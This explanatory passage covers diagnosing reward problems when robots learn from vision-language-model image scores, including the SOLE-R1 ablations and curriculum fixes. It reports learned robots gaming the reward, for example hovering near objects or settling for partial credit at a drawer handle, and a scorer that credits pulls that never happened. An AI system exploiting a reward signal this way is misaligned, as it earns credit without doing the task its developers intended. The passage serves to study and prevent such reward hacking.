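Images can miss brief events, such as a first contact, a latch releasing or a button press. The real arm acted once a second and could move up to 20 cm in each direction in that time, so a latch could release and catch again between two images. Scoring more images around the moment of contact would help, though SOLE-R1 needed about a second per image and GPT-5 about nine. A contact sensor is a more direct way to detect a change in a latch or switch. Multiplying the reward by ten would make the changes in its curve larger but would not recover an event that no image shows.

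When the view was ambiguous, SOLE-R1 tended to give a low score. This protects against reward hacking, but it also denies the robot rewards for near misses, which it needs to learn from. The fix is a better camera position. Instructing the model to score more generously would replace a weak signal with false rewards.

The shut drawer most resembles the proximity error. The gripper is at the handle and everything looks right, so the model gives credit for a pull that hasn't happened. SOLE-R1 usually gave only a moderate score in such cases, but a robot can still settle for that. The paper's ablations, which retrain the model with one ingredient missing, suggest a fix. When the simulated failures were removed but the reversed videos were kept, the robots hacked the reward much more often, for example by hovering near objects. The model evidently needs examples of grippers that reach a handle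 and fail to pull it. Removing the general spatial data also increased hacking, while removing the written explanations mainly made the reward signal flatter and noisier.

After any of these repairs, engineers should measure again how often the image scorer calls closed drawers open, using images from the newly trained robot. Parac and colleagues' VLM made this mistake on about a third of closed drawers.

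### When the reward is right and the robot still fails

If the demonstration scores higher than the robot, the developer can find the missing skill by starting attempts partway through the task. The robot first attempts the task with the drawer half open, next with its gripper on the handle, and finally from its normal position. If it succeeds from the handle but not from its normal position, it has not learned to reach the handle.

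Starting the robot partway through the task can also fix the problem. In Popov and colleagues' brick task, the agent learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone when every attempt began with both bricks on the table. When attempts began at random points along the path of an already trained controller, the agent learned the full task from the same reward in every training run. This took at most a million steps, which is less than an hour of practice on 16 robots. Without a trained controller, the starting points can come from a person's demonstration. Raising the bonus for reaching the handle instead may only produce a higher reward and a robot that stays by the handle.

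The reward may also have been high only during training, as with the robot that learned to choose a drawer by its height. The developer can recognise this by recomputing the reward in the kitchen, where it drops to zero. Adding the new cabinet to the training set might just teach the robot a second height. Training on cabinets whose middle drawers are at many heights makes height useless, so the robot has to find the drawer by its position among the others.
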